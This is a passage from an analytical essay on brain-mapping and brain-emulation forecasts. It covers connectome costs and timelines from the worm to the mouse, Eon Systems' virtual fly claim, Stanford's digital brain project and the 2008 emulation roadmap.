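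The formula also assumes that finishing the worm would complete only 1% of the innovation needed for a human. Another reader thought the main difficulty was probably understanding individual cells, which is largely the same problem in a worm and in a person, so the worm would take a very long time and larger brains would follow soon afterwards. Someone else made a comparison with the Human Genome Project, arguing that most of the work there was developing the methods. On either view, decades without a simulated worm would be compatible with a fairly short gap between the worm and the human. Nobody can estimate that gap with much confidence until somebody simulates a worm and finds out how many of the methods work on a fly or a fish.

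## Mapping the wiring: from the worm to the mouse

Researchers who map the brain's wiring have a much better record than those who try to simulate brains. They usually set concrete targets, such as mapping every neuron in a fly's brain or a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, and they have reached several of them. Cost estimates for the next target, a whole mouse brain, run from $100 million to more than $20 billion, and nearly all of that difference comes from proofreading.

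### How researchers make a connectome

MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) is the best example to follow through the whole process. It mapped about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. IARPA, an agency that funds research for US intelligence services, paid for it. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes each step.

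After fixing and staining the tissue, the team cut it into 27,972 sections about 40 nanometres thick. People watched the cutting machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it if it began to lose sections. A neuron's finest branches can shift sideways from one section to the next, so a gap of even two sections can make them impossible to follow. When the Allen Institute won its part of the contract in 2016, its brain-science president, Christof Koch, said that losing two sections in a row would mean starting over.

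Five electron microscopes then ran for about six months and produced 2 petabytes of images. Software stitched 95 million image tiles into whole sections and aligned the sections. Some sections had cracked or folded, so the team trained neural networks to estimate how far each pixel had shifted from one section to the next.

The next step was tracing, or segmentation. A neural network predicted which neighbouring points in the images belonged to the same cell, and software joined those points into neurons. Another program marked the synapses and identified the cell on each side. Bae and colleagues compared its results with 8,611 synapses identified by hand. About 96% of the synapses it marked were real, and it found 89% of the real synapses.

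People then proofread the result for splits, which break one neuron into pieces and lose real connections, and merges, which join separate neurons and add false ones. Dendrites are fairly thick, and the software gets most of them right. Axons are much thinner and have so many errors that, according to MICrONS Explorer's *Proofreading and Data Quality*, nobody should use an axon's connections for analysis until someone has proofread it. Without proofreading, researchers usually know which neuron a synapse lands on but not which neuron it came from.

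### The worm and two flies

Biologists traced the worm's wiring by hand. They took more than ten years to map its 302 neurons, according to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*. Schons puts the cost at about $16,500 per neuron, or roughly $5 million in total. The team doesn't seem to have announced a target date, so we can't call the map early or late.

Gerry Rubin, who led the fly-mapping effort at the Janelia research campus in Virginia, estimated that the early automated methods of the 2000s would have needed 250 people working for two decades, or 5,000 person-years, according to *The Most Complete Brain Map Ever Is Here*. When the FlyWire consortium published the first complete map of an adult fly's brain in October 2024, its members had spent an estimated 33 person-years on proofreading, as UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* reports. The two figures may not cover exactly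 the same work, but better software clearly removed most of the labour, as Rubin had bet it would. A forecast based on his estimate that assumed methods would stay the same would have been far too pessimistic.

A 2018 review, *Of what use is connectomics*, predicted a complete adult fly connectome "within the next few years". FlyWire finished one about six years later, close to the forecast but a little late. The timing also depended on when the team considered the map finished. According to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, an earlier version had 127,978 neurons, with the central brain fully proofread and the optic lobes about 80% complete. The final version has 139,255 neurons.

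In September 2026, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) added a map of a male fly, including its nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Januszewski and Jain, who work on the tracing software at Google, report in *A connectomics milestone* (2026) that the map has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. Their software starts from a single pixel and spreads outwards to find the other pixels of the same neuron. In 2020 the same partnership had released a proofread map of half a female brain, with 25,000 neurons. The partnership doesn't seem to have set a public deadline for the male map.

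The male map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. Assuming 2,000 working hours in a year, the labour per neuron was

$$\frac{33 \times 2{,}000}{139{,}255} \approx 0.47 \text{ hours for FlyWire, and } \frac{44 \times 2{,}000}{166{,}000} \approx 0.53 \text{ hours for the male.}$$

That is about half an hour per neuron, near the 20 to 30 minutes that Schons gives for proofreading a fly neuron. The teams may have counted their hours differently, and the male map includes the nerve cord, but the labour per neuron apparently didn't fall between the two maps. No finished whole-brain map yet shows the big savings that people expect from newer AI tools.

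### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

MICrONS had the clearest advance target of these projects. IARPA committed $100 million in 2016 and chose three teams, each with its own five-year plan. The project aimed to map all the circuitry in a cubic millimetre of rodent cortex and record the activity and connections of 100,000 neurons, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*.

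One team planned to use rats, and another hoped to label every neuron with a DNA barcode. The published map came from the third team, a partnership of Baylor College of Medicine, the Allen Institute and Princeton. Baylor recorded neurons in a piece of a mouse's brain while the mouse watched film clips, the Allen Institute sliced and imaged that piece, and Princeton traced the neurons.

MICrONS Explorer, the project's data site, lists 11 June 2021 as the date of the map's first public version, five years and three months after the announcement. The main paper followed in April 2025. The dimensions in the paper, measured in the living brain, give a volume of 0.93 cubic millimetres, while those on the website give 1.02, so it is debatable whether the team reached its target volume. The team recorded 75,909 neurons, about three-quarters of the planned number. The map contains more than 200,000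 cells, of which about 120,000 are neurons, and 524 million synapses.

The map falls well short of "all the circuitry" because few of its axons have been proofread. The team processed the tissue in two parts. In the larger part, which holds about 65% of the sections, the software and proofreaders had separated 84,035 neurons by the time of the paper, but only 1,433 had proofread axons. By 28 September 2026 that number had risen to 2,304, according to MICrONS Explorer's *CAVE Query*. Proofreaders had followed 802 of these axons, or about 1% of the neurons, to every end they could find. Nobody had proofread the smaller part when the team released it. These numbers are hard to reconcile with Princeton University's (2025) announcement that "a major portion of the diagram has been proofread".

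At the pace of the last two years, proofreading the remaining axons in the larger part would take almost 190 years. Nobody plans to proofread them all. Proofreaders work on the cells that researchers ask for. A single proofread axon can have hundreds or thousands of synapses, so even 2,304 proofread axons make a very useful dataset.

| Map | Target announced beforehand | What arrived |
|---|---|---|
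| Worm | No known date | 302 neurons, 1986 |
| Adult female fly brain | "Within the next few years" (2018) | 139,255 neurons, October 2024 |
| Male fly brain and nerve cord | No known date | More than 166,000 neurons, September 2026 |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | Five years from 2016, with 100,000 neurons recorded | First version June 2021, with about 76,000 neurons recorded and few axons proofread |

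IARPA also wanted MICrONS to reverse-engineer the brain's algorithms and use them to build software with human-like performance, a goal that was much harder to plan. In its summary, *MICrONS*, IARPA reports that the teams delivered pattern-recognition algorithms that coped better with noise. That is a real result, but far from human-like performance. The mathematician David Mumford, who wasn't part of the programme, had predicted this uneven outcome in 2016. He called the mapping "real progress" but was more sceptical about transferring the findings to artificial networks.

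In 1979 Francis Crick famously wrote that "it is no use asking for the impossible", and gave as his example the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. The map and its accompanying recordings came close to this, and the task now looks expensive rather than impossible. Crick hasn't strictly been proved wrong yet, because most of the mapped axons contain errors and the recordings cover only excitatory neurons in some layers.

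### What a whole mouse brain would cost

In 2021, participants in a series of US government workshops estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would take 5 to 10 years with the technology of the time, not including tracing or proofreading (NIH BRAIN Initiative, *Brain Connectivity Workshop Series*, 2021).

The most influential full estimate came from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, in 2023. Schons summarises it as $200–300 million for imaging, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and $7–21 billion for proofreading. The whole project would take up to 17 years. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* recommends a mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years and estimates that proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time.

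The dollar figures are rough. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) repeats Wellcome's proofreading estimate of $7–21 billion but breaks it down as $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, which comes to $14–30 billion.

The cost of proofreading is the number of neurons $N$ times the hours per neuron $h$ times the hourly cost of a proofreader $w$:

$$C = N \times h \times w$$

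For a mouse's 70 million neurons, Wellcome's 100,000 person-years imply

$$h = \frac{100{,}000 \times 2{,}000}{70{,}000{,}000} \approx 2.9 \text{ hours}$$

The low estimate of $7 billion works out to $35 an hour for the same labour. But Schons writes that proofreading a mouse neuron can take 40 hours (14 times Wellcome's figure) or more. The MICrONS data support him, since each axon needs 100 to 1,000 edits and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week, which means 7 to 100 hours per axon. Wellcome seems to have assumed either better software or less thorough proofreading.

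Google's newer tracing tool, PATHFINDER, might cut the work sharply. Its neural network has learned from thousands of proofread neurons what a real neuron looks like. When the software proposes joining two fragments, the network scores whether the result is plausible, so people have fewer mistakes to find. Schons reports that it reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80. What that would mean for a mouse depends on the starting point:

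| Assumption | Hours per neuron | Person-years | Cost at $35 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons's figure for today | 40 | 1.4 million | $98 billion |
| Wellcome's estimate | 2.9 | 100,000 | $7 billion |
| Schons's figure, cut 80-fold | 0.5 | 17,500 | $1.2 billion |
| Wellcome's estimate, cut 80-fold | 0.04 | 1,250 | $88 million |

Schons also gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If that means an hour of human work, a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours and cost about $260 million, which falls between the last two rows.

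These numbers make the boldest recent claim look optimistic. Schons writes that new methods offer a path to a full mouse map in about five years for $100 million. That is $1.43 per neuron for the whole process, but he says proofreading alone now costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron. Later in the same essay he gives an estimate that is easier to believe, putting the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, though even that assumes proofreading will be almost fully automated.

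His $100 million path relies partly on E11 Bio, a non-profit that wants to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its method, PRISM, mainly combines expansion microscopy with coloured barcodes. Expansion microscopy, the tissue-swelling technique that Boyden and Körding want to use on worms, makes ordinary light microscopes powerful enough for this work. The barcode is a random combination of proteins that each neuron makes. If two fragments have different barcodes, the software shouldn't join them, however close together they are.

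E11's pilot study used 18 proteins, which allow $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ combinations. Giving every neuron in a mouse brain its own code would take at least 27 proteins, and in practice more, because random assignment produces duplicates. Duplicates matter mainly when neurons with the same code run close together, so a smaller set may be enough.

In December 2024 Payne, writing for E11, predicted that a mouse connectome "could happen in just five years", at a hundredth of the cost. E11 was looking for partners at the time, so it had a reason to be optimistic. But its progress can be checked, because it aims to increase the volume it images roughly tenfold every year. To reach 500 cubic millimetres by December 2029, it would need to be at about half a cubic millimetre by now, December 2026, and at 5 a year later.

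Storage is also a problem. Payne estimates that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so he wants to process and compress the data as they arrive. But proofreaders go back to the images to settle doubtful cases, and if compression discards a detail they need, a mistake may be permanent.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has set more cautious targets. Its BRAIN CONNECTS programme, launched in 2023, aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033, according to Schons. NIH RePORTER's *BRAIN CONNECTS* describes one project that plans to image 10 cubic millimetres, a fiftieth of the brain, and to map the hippocampal formation. The 2028 target is easy to check, but NIH could meet the 2033 target without anyone finishing a mouse connectome, a weakness it shares with the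 Human Brain Project's platforms.

### Is it another Human Genome Project?

Advocates often compare brain mapping with the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 with a target of 2005 and finished in April 2003. Even that success depended on how "finished" was defined, because the sequence left out about 8% of the genome, which researchers didn't fill in until 2022.

The comparison with genome sequencing suits a connectome much better than it suited the Human Brain Project, whose supporters also used it. Like a genome, a connectome has parts that people can count, and researchers had a working method before they scaled it up. They can measure their speed and cost, work out how far both must improve, and publish useful pieces along the way. The cost per neuron has also fallen as automation improved, from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for recent small animals.

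Genome researchers could copy DNA and read the same stretch many times so that random errors cancelled out, but a connectomics team has one brain and destroys it by cutting it. Researchers in 2021 still faced "profound challenges" in dividing a whole mouse brain into manageable blocks without losing tissue, according to the NIH workshop report, and more microscopes won't solve this technical problem.

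Brain size is also a bigger obstacle than neuron counts suggest. Payne puts the mouse brain at about 6,500 times the size of a fly's, although it has only about 500 times as many neurons. Each mouse neuron therefore takes up about 13 times as much tissue, which means more branches to trace and more places to make a mistake.

A single map would also be less useful as a reference than a single genome. Any two people share nearly all of their DNA sequence, so one genome is a good guide to the rest. Nobody yet knows how much wiring varies between mouse brains. The workshop participants suggested comparing small regions across many mice, and Wellcome also recommends mapping many smaller pieces alongside the whole brain. A project that needs several brains will cost more than one that needs a single brain, even if later maps are cheaper.

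Finally, the genome project had a budget and a deadline for the finished product, but mapping the whole mouse brain has neither yet. Payne's estimate of five years and Wellcome's of 10 to 15 are for what would be possible with funding. Without it, both will prove too short, even if all their technical assumptions are right.

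## Promises made in 2026: an "uploaded" fly, a mouse brain and a human digital twin

Some of the boldest claims about simulated brains are too recent to judge. In early March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, then walks on and eats. On 8 March its chief executive called the fly "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026). The company also said it wanted to emulate a mouse brain within two years. In November, Stanford University launched a five-year project to build what reporters called a digital twin of the human brain.

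### How the virtual fly works

Two days after Andregg's post, Eon Systems published a much more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). It describes the fly as an integration of models that other researchers had already published.

The brain is a model that Philip Shiu, who also worked on Eon's fly, published with colleagues in Nature in 2024. It treats each of about 140,000 neurons in the fly connectome as a leaky integrate-and-fire point neuron. Nobody measured the synaptic weights. The model derives them from the map:

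$$w_{ij} = k\,\sigma_j\,n_{ij}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, and $k$ is a scaling constant. The sign $\sigma_j$ is +1 if neuron $j$ is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory. Software infers the sign from the appearance of the neuron's synapses. If one neuron has 30 synapses onto a cell and another has 10, the model gives the first three times the influence, whatever the real strengths of the synapses are.

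The body is NeuroMechFly, EPFL's simulated fly, which has 87 joints and is based on an X-ray scan of a real fly. It comes with ready-made programs, called controllers, that move its legs. Eon slightly modified the walking controller, which had been trained to imitate real flies.

A program passes signals between brain and body in a loop. When the fly grooms, for example, the loop works like this:

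1. Virtual dust builds up on the antennae, and the program activates the touch-sensing neurons that would respond to it in a living fly.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time, and activity spreads through the wiring.
3. The program reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body. Here it reads the ones known to trigger antennal grooming.
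4. If they are active, a controller moves the front legs for the next 15 milliseconds. The body's new state then determines what the fly senses next.

The other behaviours work the same way, with different neurons at each end:

| Behaviour | What the fly senses | Neurons the program reads |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming | Dust on the antennae | Antennal descending neurons |
| Turning | Taste cues | DNa01 and DNa02 |
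| Walking forwards | Taste cues | oDN1 |
| Eating | Sugar on the legs or mouthparts | MN9, a motor neuron of the mouthparts |

A living fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and Eon reads only a handful of them. These neurons lead to the nerve cord, which coordinates the fly's six legs, but Eon's model has no nerve cord. The team compares its approach to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict where the fly goes, but it leaves the problem of walking outside the brain model.

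The brain model barely uses vision either. Eon added a separate model of the fly's visual system and fed its activity into the brain model, but the write-up calls this activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the simulated fly does.

### Why a short script could make much the same video

Suppose a programmer replaced the brain model with three rules: if there is enough dust on the antennae, groom; otherwise, if the mouth touches sugar, eat; otherwise, turn towards the stronger taste and walk. The same controllers would still move the legs, and the fly would probably look much the same to a viewer.

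A realistic virtual fly doesn't need a connectome. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks and flies under the control of an artificial neural network trained to copy the movements of real flies.

The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, goes further in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It argues that a body with built-in walking and grooming can make even the output of a random generator look like behaviour. It also points out that Eon's arena may be so simple that the fly has only one sensible thing to do at each moment and never has to choose.

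The wiring may still have contributed to the fly's behavior. Shiu's model had already reproduced the pathways from taste to feeding and from antennal touch to grooming without a body, so the signals in the video may well take realistic routes through the brain. Eon could test how much the wiring matters by shuffling the connections, as Minnick and colleagues did with their fly, but neither Andregg's post nor the write-up reports such a test.

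The links between neurons and actions also matter, and Eon's team chose them by hand. In September 2026, hobbyists connected the new map of a male fly's nervous system to the video game Doom, according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026). Flies have no neurons for playing Doom, so somebody had to decide what the neurons' activity would do in the game.

### What "91% behavior accuracy" means

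Andregg wrote that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy" with only the connections, their signs, weights based on synapse counts and the simple neuron model. He presented this as evidence that the wiring holds most of the information. But the fly in the video also needed trained controllers and hand-chosen links between brain and body. He mentioned the links further down, among his caveats.

Eon has not explained what the 91% measures, and the write-up doesn't include the number. A reporter with a master's-level background in animal behaviour could not work it out either, according to The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026). The figure most likely comes from tests of Shiu's model without a body. Co-founder Alexander Wissner-Gross's own announcement, excerpted by Human Progress, had credited the bodiless model with predicting motor behaviour at 95% accuracy. If the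 91% also comes from such tests, it does not measure how well the virtual fly behaves.

Even a real behavioural score of 91% would need a baseline for comparison. Suppose a living fly in the same arena walks 91% of the time and grooms or eats the rest of the time. A program that always walks would match the fly's behaviour 91% of the time without simulating a brain.

### Did Eon upload a fly?

Eon concedes most of its critics' points in its write-up. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, so the virtual fly cannot become full or remember where it found food. Escape from a looming shadow works in the brain model but not yet in the body. The team warns against treating the results as proof that structure alone is enough to reproduce all of a fly's behavior.

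Neuroscientists mainly objected to the word "uploaded" and the lack of evidence for it. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, told The Verge that he expected a full account of the method and a comparison with real flies on clearly defined measures. He added that "the fly does not fly". Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain, because its model lacked details such as neurotransmitters and the strengths of connections. This is slightly unfair, since the model includes both, though only as estimates.

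One critic, Ken Hayworth, was an adviser to Eon. He had told Kaufman in 2011 how little was known about the worm's synapses, and he wrote that his most important advice to the company had been not to announce an upload without very good evidence. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes him calling that advice "unheeded". The article also calls "uploaded" hype but describes the experiment as still worth celebrating.

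Andregg stood by the claim when The Verge asked him about it, saying "I don't think of uploading as a binary concept" and describing different levels of upload. Sandberg and Bostrom also rank brain emulation in levels, which supports his view, but they don't count the lowest levels as emulation. Andregg did not say which level his fly had reached. If any model built on a real wiring map is a partial upload, then Shiu's model was one in 2024, two years before Eon's announcement.

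In the same thread, he also used the word in a much stricter sense, writing that a successful high-fidelity upload of a person "should feel like you", with your memories and values. The fly is a simulation whose brain and body come from different flies, so it isn't a copy of any one animal, and it has no memories to carry over. It is useful for studying how a brain model might control a body.

Many readers got the opposite impression. Marginal Revolution's *A Fly Has Been Uploaded* (2026) stated that "this is not a simulation", though it noted that the work was unpublished. Tangermann's headline, *Researchers Upload Fly’s Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, also treated the upload as a fact.

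Eon does not seem to have shown a better fly since its March demonstration. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), an investor blog post from December, still describes that demonstration and repeats the 91%. In March Eon also promised to share a framework for specifying how faithful an emulation is in the "medium-term future". The framework could settle which level the fly has reached, but it does not appear to be public yet.

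### A mouse brain by March 2028

The Verge reported that Eon aims to emulate an entire mouse brain in two years, or by about March 2028. The stated aim includes no probability or criteria for success. Andregg was more cautious about human brains. Asked when anyone would model the full human connectome, he said it "really depends on funding", according to Mindplex. He called scanning and tracing a known engineering problem and said the biggest uncertainty was how to model the neurons.

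Eon's date for the mouse is earlier than even optimistic forecasts for easier tasks. In December 2024 Payne suggested that a mouse wiring map alone could take five years, which would be the end of 2029. In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported estimates that a full emulation of a fly or zebrafish was three to eight years away, so Eon would have to emulate a mouse brain at least a year before the earliest estimate for a fly.

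The imaging alone makes the date very unlikely. Wellcome's plan for a mouse brain needs 20 electron microscopes for about five years, or 100 microscope-years. To do the same work in two years, Eon would need

$$\frac{20 \times 5}{2} = 50 \text{ microscopes}$$

running from the day of the announcement, with no time left for proofreading or for building the model. Another kind of microscope might be faster, but nobody has yet imaged a whole mouse brain in enough detail to trace its wiring. A forecaster could reasonably put the chance of a full emulation by March 2028 below 1%.

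A large model labelled "mouse" is much more likely. The Fugaku simulation of a mouse cortex already connects 86 brain regions, according to SciTechDaily. By 2028, somebody could run 70 million simplified neurons and call the result a mouse brain, a kind of claim IBM's critics would recognise. Anyone scoring Eon's claim should decide now that such a model won't count.

### Stanford's digital twin

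The Stanford Digital Brain Project began on 2 November 2026. Its team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on the data, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That averages about 140 hours per person. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

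The team will use two machines because neither measures both location and timing well. A powerful MRI scanner locates activity to within about a millimetre, but it tracks blood oxygen, which changes slowly. A wearable helmet detects neurons' magnetic fields with millisecond timing but locates their source poorly. In the first of ten rounds of experiments, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. Each person will use the two machines at different times, so the model has to combine the recordings.

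The Stanford team will train a large artificial network to predict the recordings, rather than build a model from neurons and synapses as Blue Brain did. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) calls the goal a "predictive model". It also proposes that a model forced to match both kinds of recording, as well as people's behaviour, will reveal activity in finer detail than either machine can record, rivalling electrodes inside the brain. This hypothesis is doubtful, because a cubic millimetre of cortex contains thousands of neurons and many different patterns of activity among them could produce the same signal.

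"Digital twin" has meant several things in this field. EPFL's *Simulating how fruit flies see, smell, and navigate* uses "twin" for the first NeuroMechFly, a model of the body. In 2025 Stanford researchers used the term for a network trained on recordings from a mouse's visual cortex. Stanford Medicine (2025) reports that one such twin predicted the types of thousands of neurons and the connections between them, and that the researchers checked these predictions against the MICrONS map of the same mouse. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) reserves the term for a copy of a single brain that can still learn and respond as the original would, which amounts to an emulation.

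Stanford's model could be excellent without being a twin in that strict sense. Neuroscientists also disagree about how much it would explain. In The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), Patrick Mineault and Bing Brunton, whose team used a worm's connectome to control a virtual fly, debate whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps people understand the brain.

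The most useful test would be whether the model can predict the effects of an intervention. In *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026), Daniel Yamins, one of the Stanford researchers, says he wants to know where to perturb a diseased brain to move it to a healthy state. A model that predicts ordinary activity well can still fail this test, for the same reason that two models of a worm can predict the same response to every touch but different effects from removing a neuron. As of 11 November, the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants.

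### How to check these claims later

Stanford plans to test its model on conditions left out of training, on data from other laboratories and against simpler models. These are good tests, but the team does not seem to have published a score that would count as success or a date for the finished model. Eon has not published criteria for its mouse either. Except for Stanford's data target, the criteria below are therefore suggestions.

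| Claim | When to check | What should count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Eon's uploaded fly | Now | The fly beats shuffled wiring and a rule script, matches brain recordings from living flies, and learns as they do |
| Eon's mouse brain emulation | March 2028 | A model with at least 90% of a mouse's neurons, wired from a real map, that behaves and learns like a mouse in situations nobody tuned it for |
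| Stanford's data | November 2031 | About 14,000 hours from roughly 100 people, available to outside researchers |
| Stanford's predictive model | November 2031, when data collection should end | It predicts responses to new tasks better than simpler models, by a margin fixed before the test |
| A human digital twin in the strict sense | No date given | It predicts how one particular person will respond, learn and react to brain stimulation |

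Eon could run part of the fly test immediately, because it already has the software to shuffle the wiring and film the result.

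## Forecasts built from models: the 2008 roadmap and its successors

Most of the forecasts so far came from people running a project or raising money for one. A few researchers instead tried to calculate when a human brain emulation would become possible, mainly from trends in computing and microscopy. They had less reason to name an early date, though they weren't entirely neutral. Zanichelli and colleagues hoped their 2025 report would attract people to the field, and one of them, Philip Shiu, also worked on Eon's fly.

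### How the 2008 roadmap turned trends into dates

Sandberg and Bostrom didn't know how much detail an emulation needs, so they listed 11 levels, from high-level modules like those of classic AI (level 1) down to quantum interactions (level 11). Levels 4 to 6 cover the range that most experts at their workshop favoured. For each level, the two made a rough count of the parts in a human brain and multiplied:

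$$\text{memory} = \text{parts} \times \text{bytes per part}$$

$$\text{speed} = \text{parts} \times \text{operations per update} \times \text{updates per second}$$

At level 4, for example, $10^{15}$ connections at 8 bytes each need 8 petabytes of memory. The 2008 roadmap then extended past trends to find the year in which $1 million would buy enough hardware. Memory per dollar had grown tenfold every 4.8 years. Processing per dollar had grown tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers, but only every 6.4 years for ordinary computers.

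| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (petabytes) | Operations per second | Enough memory | Enough speed, supercomputer trend | Enough speed, ordinary computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Spiking point neurons | 8 | $10^{18}$ | 2019 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Neurons divided into electrical compartments | 10 | $10^{22}$ | 2019 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Level 5 plus the chemistry of each compartment | 1,000 | $10^{25}$ | 2029 | 2044 | 2087 |

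A project with $1 billion could reach that speed 11 years earlier on the supercomputer trend, or 19 years earlier on the other trend. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is detailed enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one to two decades earlier. The deadline for the human forecast has not yet passed.

Moving from level 4 to level 6 delays the date by 25 years on the faster trend and by 45 years on the slower one. The gap between the two levels' dates comes from not knowing which details of a neuron matter, so better data on computers would not narrow it.

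The table also appears to contain two errors. Multiplying the level 4 inputs ($10^{15}$ connections, 10 operations, 1,000 updates a second) gives $10^{19}$ operations a second, but the table lists $10^{18}$. The supercomputer dates also don't fit a budget of $1 million. Under the roadmap's price formula, $1 million buys $10^{18}$ operations a second in about 2026. The 2019 date fits a budget of about $100 million, roughly what the fastest computer cost in 2008.

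### The roadmap against the machines of 2026

The forecast of record supercomputer speeds was fairly good. Roadrunner, the fastest machine of 2008, had just passed $10^{15}$ operations a second, and Frontier reached $10^{18}$ in 2022, three years behind the trend.

On price, the two trends had very different fates. Renting one of Nvidia's H100 chips costs about $2 an hour, so $1 million pays for 57 of them for a year. Each performs about 67 trillion operations a second in the ordinary arithmetic that brain models use, which gives

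$$57 \times 6.7 \times 10^{13} \approx 3.8 \times 10^{15} \text{ operations per second.}$$

For 2026, the formula for ordinary computers predicts $2.3 \times 10^{15}$ and the one for supercomputers predicts $7.5 \times 10^{17}$. After 18 years, the cautious trend was therefore correct to within a factor of two, while the optimistic one was off by a factor of about 200. Renting isn't quite the same as buying, and newer chips offer better value than the H100, but neither difference is nearly large enough to explain the factor of 200.

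The memory forecast was far too optimistic. It predicted that $1 million would buy eight petabytes by 2019, or 12.5 cents a gigabyte, but in 2026 ordinary computer memory still costs at least several dollars a gigabyte. This matters because Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the connections between chips, rather than raw speed, as the main hardware obstacles to simulating mammal brains. Sandberg and Bostrom partly foresaw the problem. They noticed that the time needed to read data from memory was improving only tenfold every 19 years, and warned that updating everything a computer stores would take longer and longer.

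Even so, a rich enough organisation could run a level 4 model of human size today. Schons estimates that such a model, using the simplest neurons, would need about 20,000 graphics chips, 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and $10^{19}$ operations a second, which matches the corrected figure for level 4. The largest AI data centres have more chips than that.

### The roadmap's other predictions

Sandberg and Bostrom also described steps on the way to a human emulation. They gave dates for only a few of them.

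| Prediction | Date given | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopes with 1,000 beams | About 2018 | Missed |
| A detailed connectome of "the brain" | "Very near future" | Missed for every mammal; the adult fly's arrived in 2024 |
| Simulating the body will not be a major bottleneck | None | Correct so far, at least for flies |
| Working out from scans how neurons function | None | Partly reached: software infers whether a fly's synapse excites or inhibits, but not its true strength |
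| A full inventory of a small nervous system, including its cells' electrical properties | None | Not reached |
| An automated path from tissue to simulation | None | Not reached, since people still proofread |
| Emulation of a worm, then of an insect or snail that can learn | None | Not reached |
| Emulation of a mouse or rat | One to two decades before mid-century | Not reached, but not yet due |

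The microscope forecast shows how missing an engineering target can delay later milestones. A 1,000-beam machine would have imaged a billion voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that 1,000 such machines could image a human brain in less than four years, provided that only a tenth of the tissue needed the highest resolution. The best machines of 2026 image 100 to 200 million voxels a second, so 1,000 of them would take 17 to 35 years.

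Sandberg and Bostrom cite an earlier forecast that was also wrong. In a 1989 technical report, Ralph Merkle, who later took part in their workshop, predicted that a complete analysis of the wiring of something as large as a human brain was "only a few decades away". Almost four decades later, nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse brain.

The roadmap's biggest misjudgment was about what would hold the field back. It listed computing power and money for scanning facilities as the most likely obstacles to large simulations. But it also described estimating a neuron's properties from images as the hardest and least understood part of interpreting a scan. The roadmap had therefore identified the main gap in knowledge, but it had no trend for estimating when that gap would close.

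### Sandberg's Monte Carlo model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, replaced the single dates with a probability distribution. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain input at random, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios with these inputs:

| Input | How he drew it |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Centred near level 5, with a spread of about one level |
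| Budget for the computer | $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely |
| Computing power per dollar | S-shaped curves fitted to random resamples of historical data |
| Start of serious work on scanning | Some time in the next 30 years |
| Time from then to a successful scan | Average of 10 years, standard deviation of 10 |
| Time from then to turning scans into working models | Standard deviation of 30 years |

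An emulation arrives when the slowest of three things is ready:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{hardware}},\ T_{\text{scanning}},\ T_{\text{neuroscience}})$$

Taking the latest of the three dates pushes the forecast back. If each of the three independently had an even chance of being ready by 2060, the chance that all three were ready by then would be $0.5^3 = 12.5\%$.

The median arrival date was 2064. Half of the successful scenarios fell between 2053 and 2080, and Sandberg put the chance of an emulation before 2040 at 2.4%. These figures assume that emulation is possible. In 20% of scenarios, computers never became good enough.

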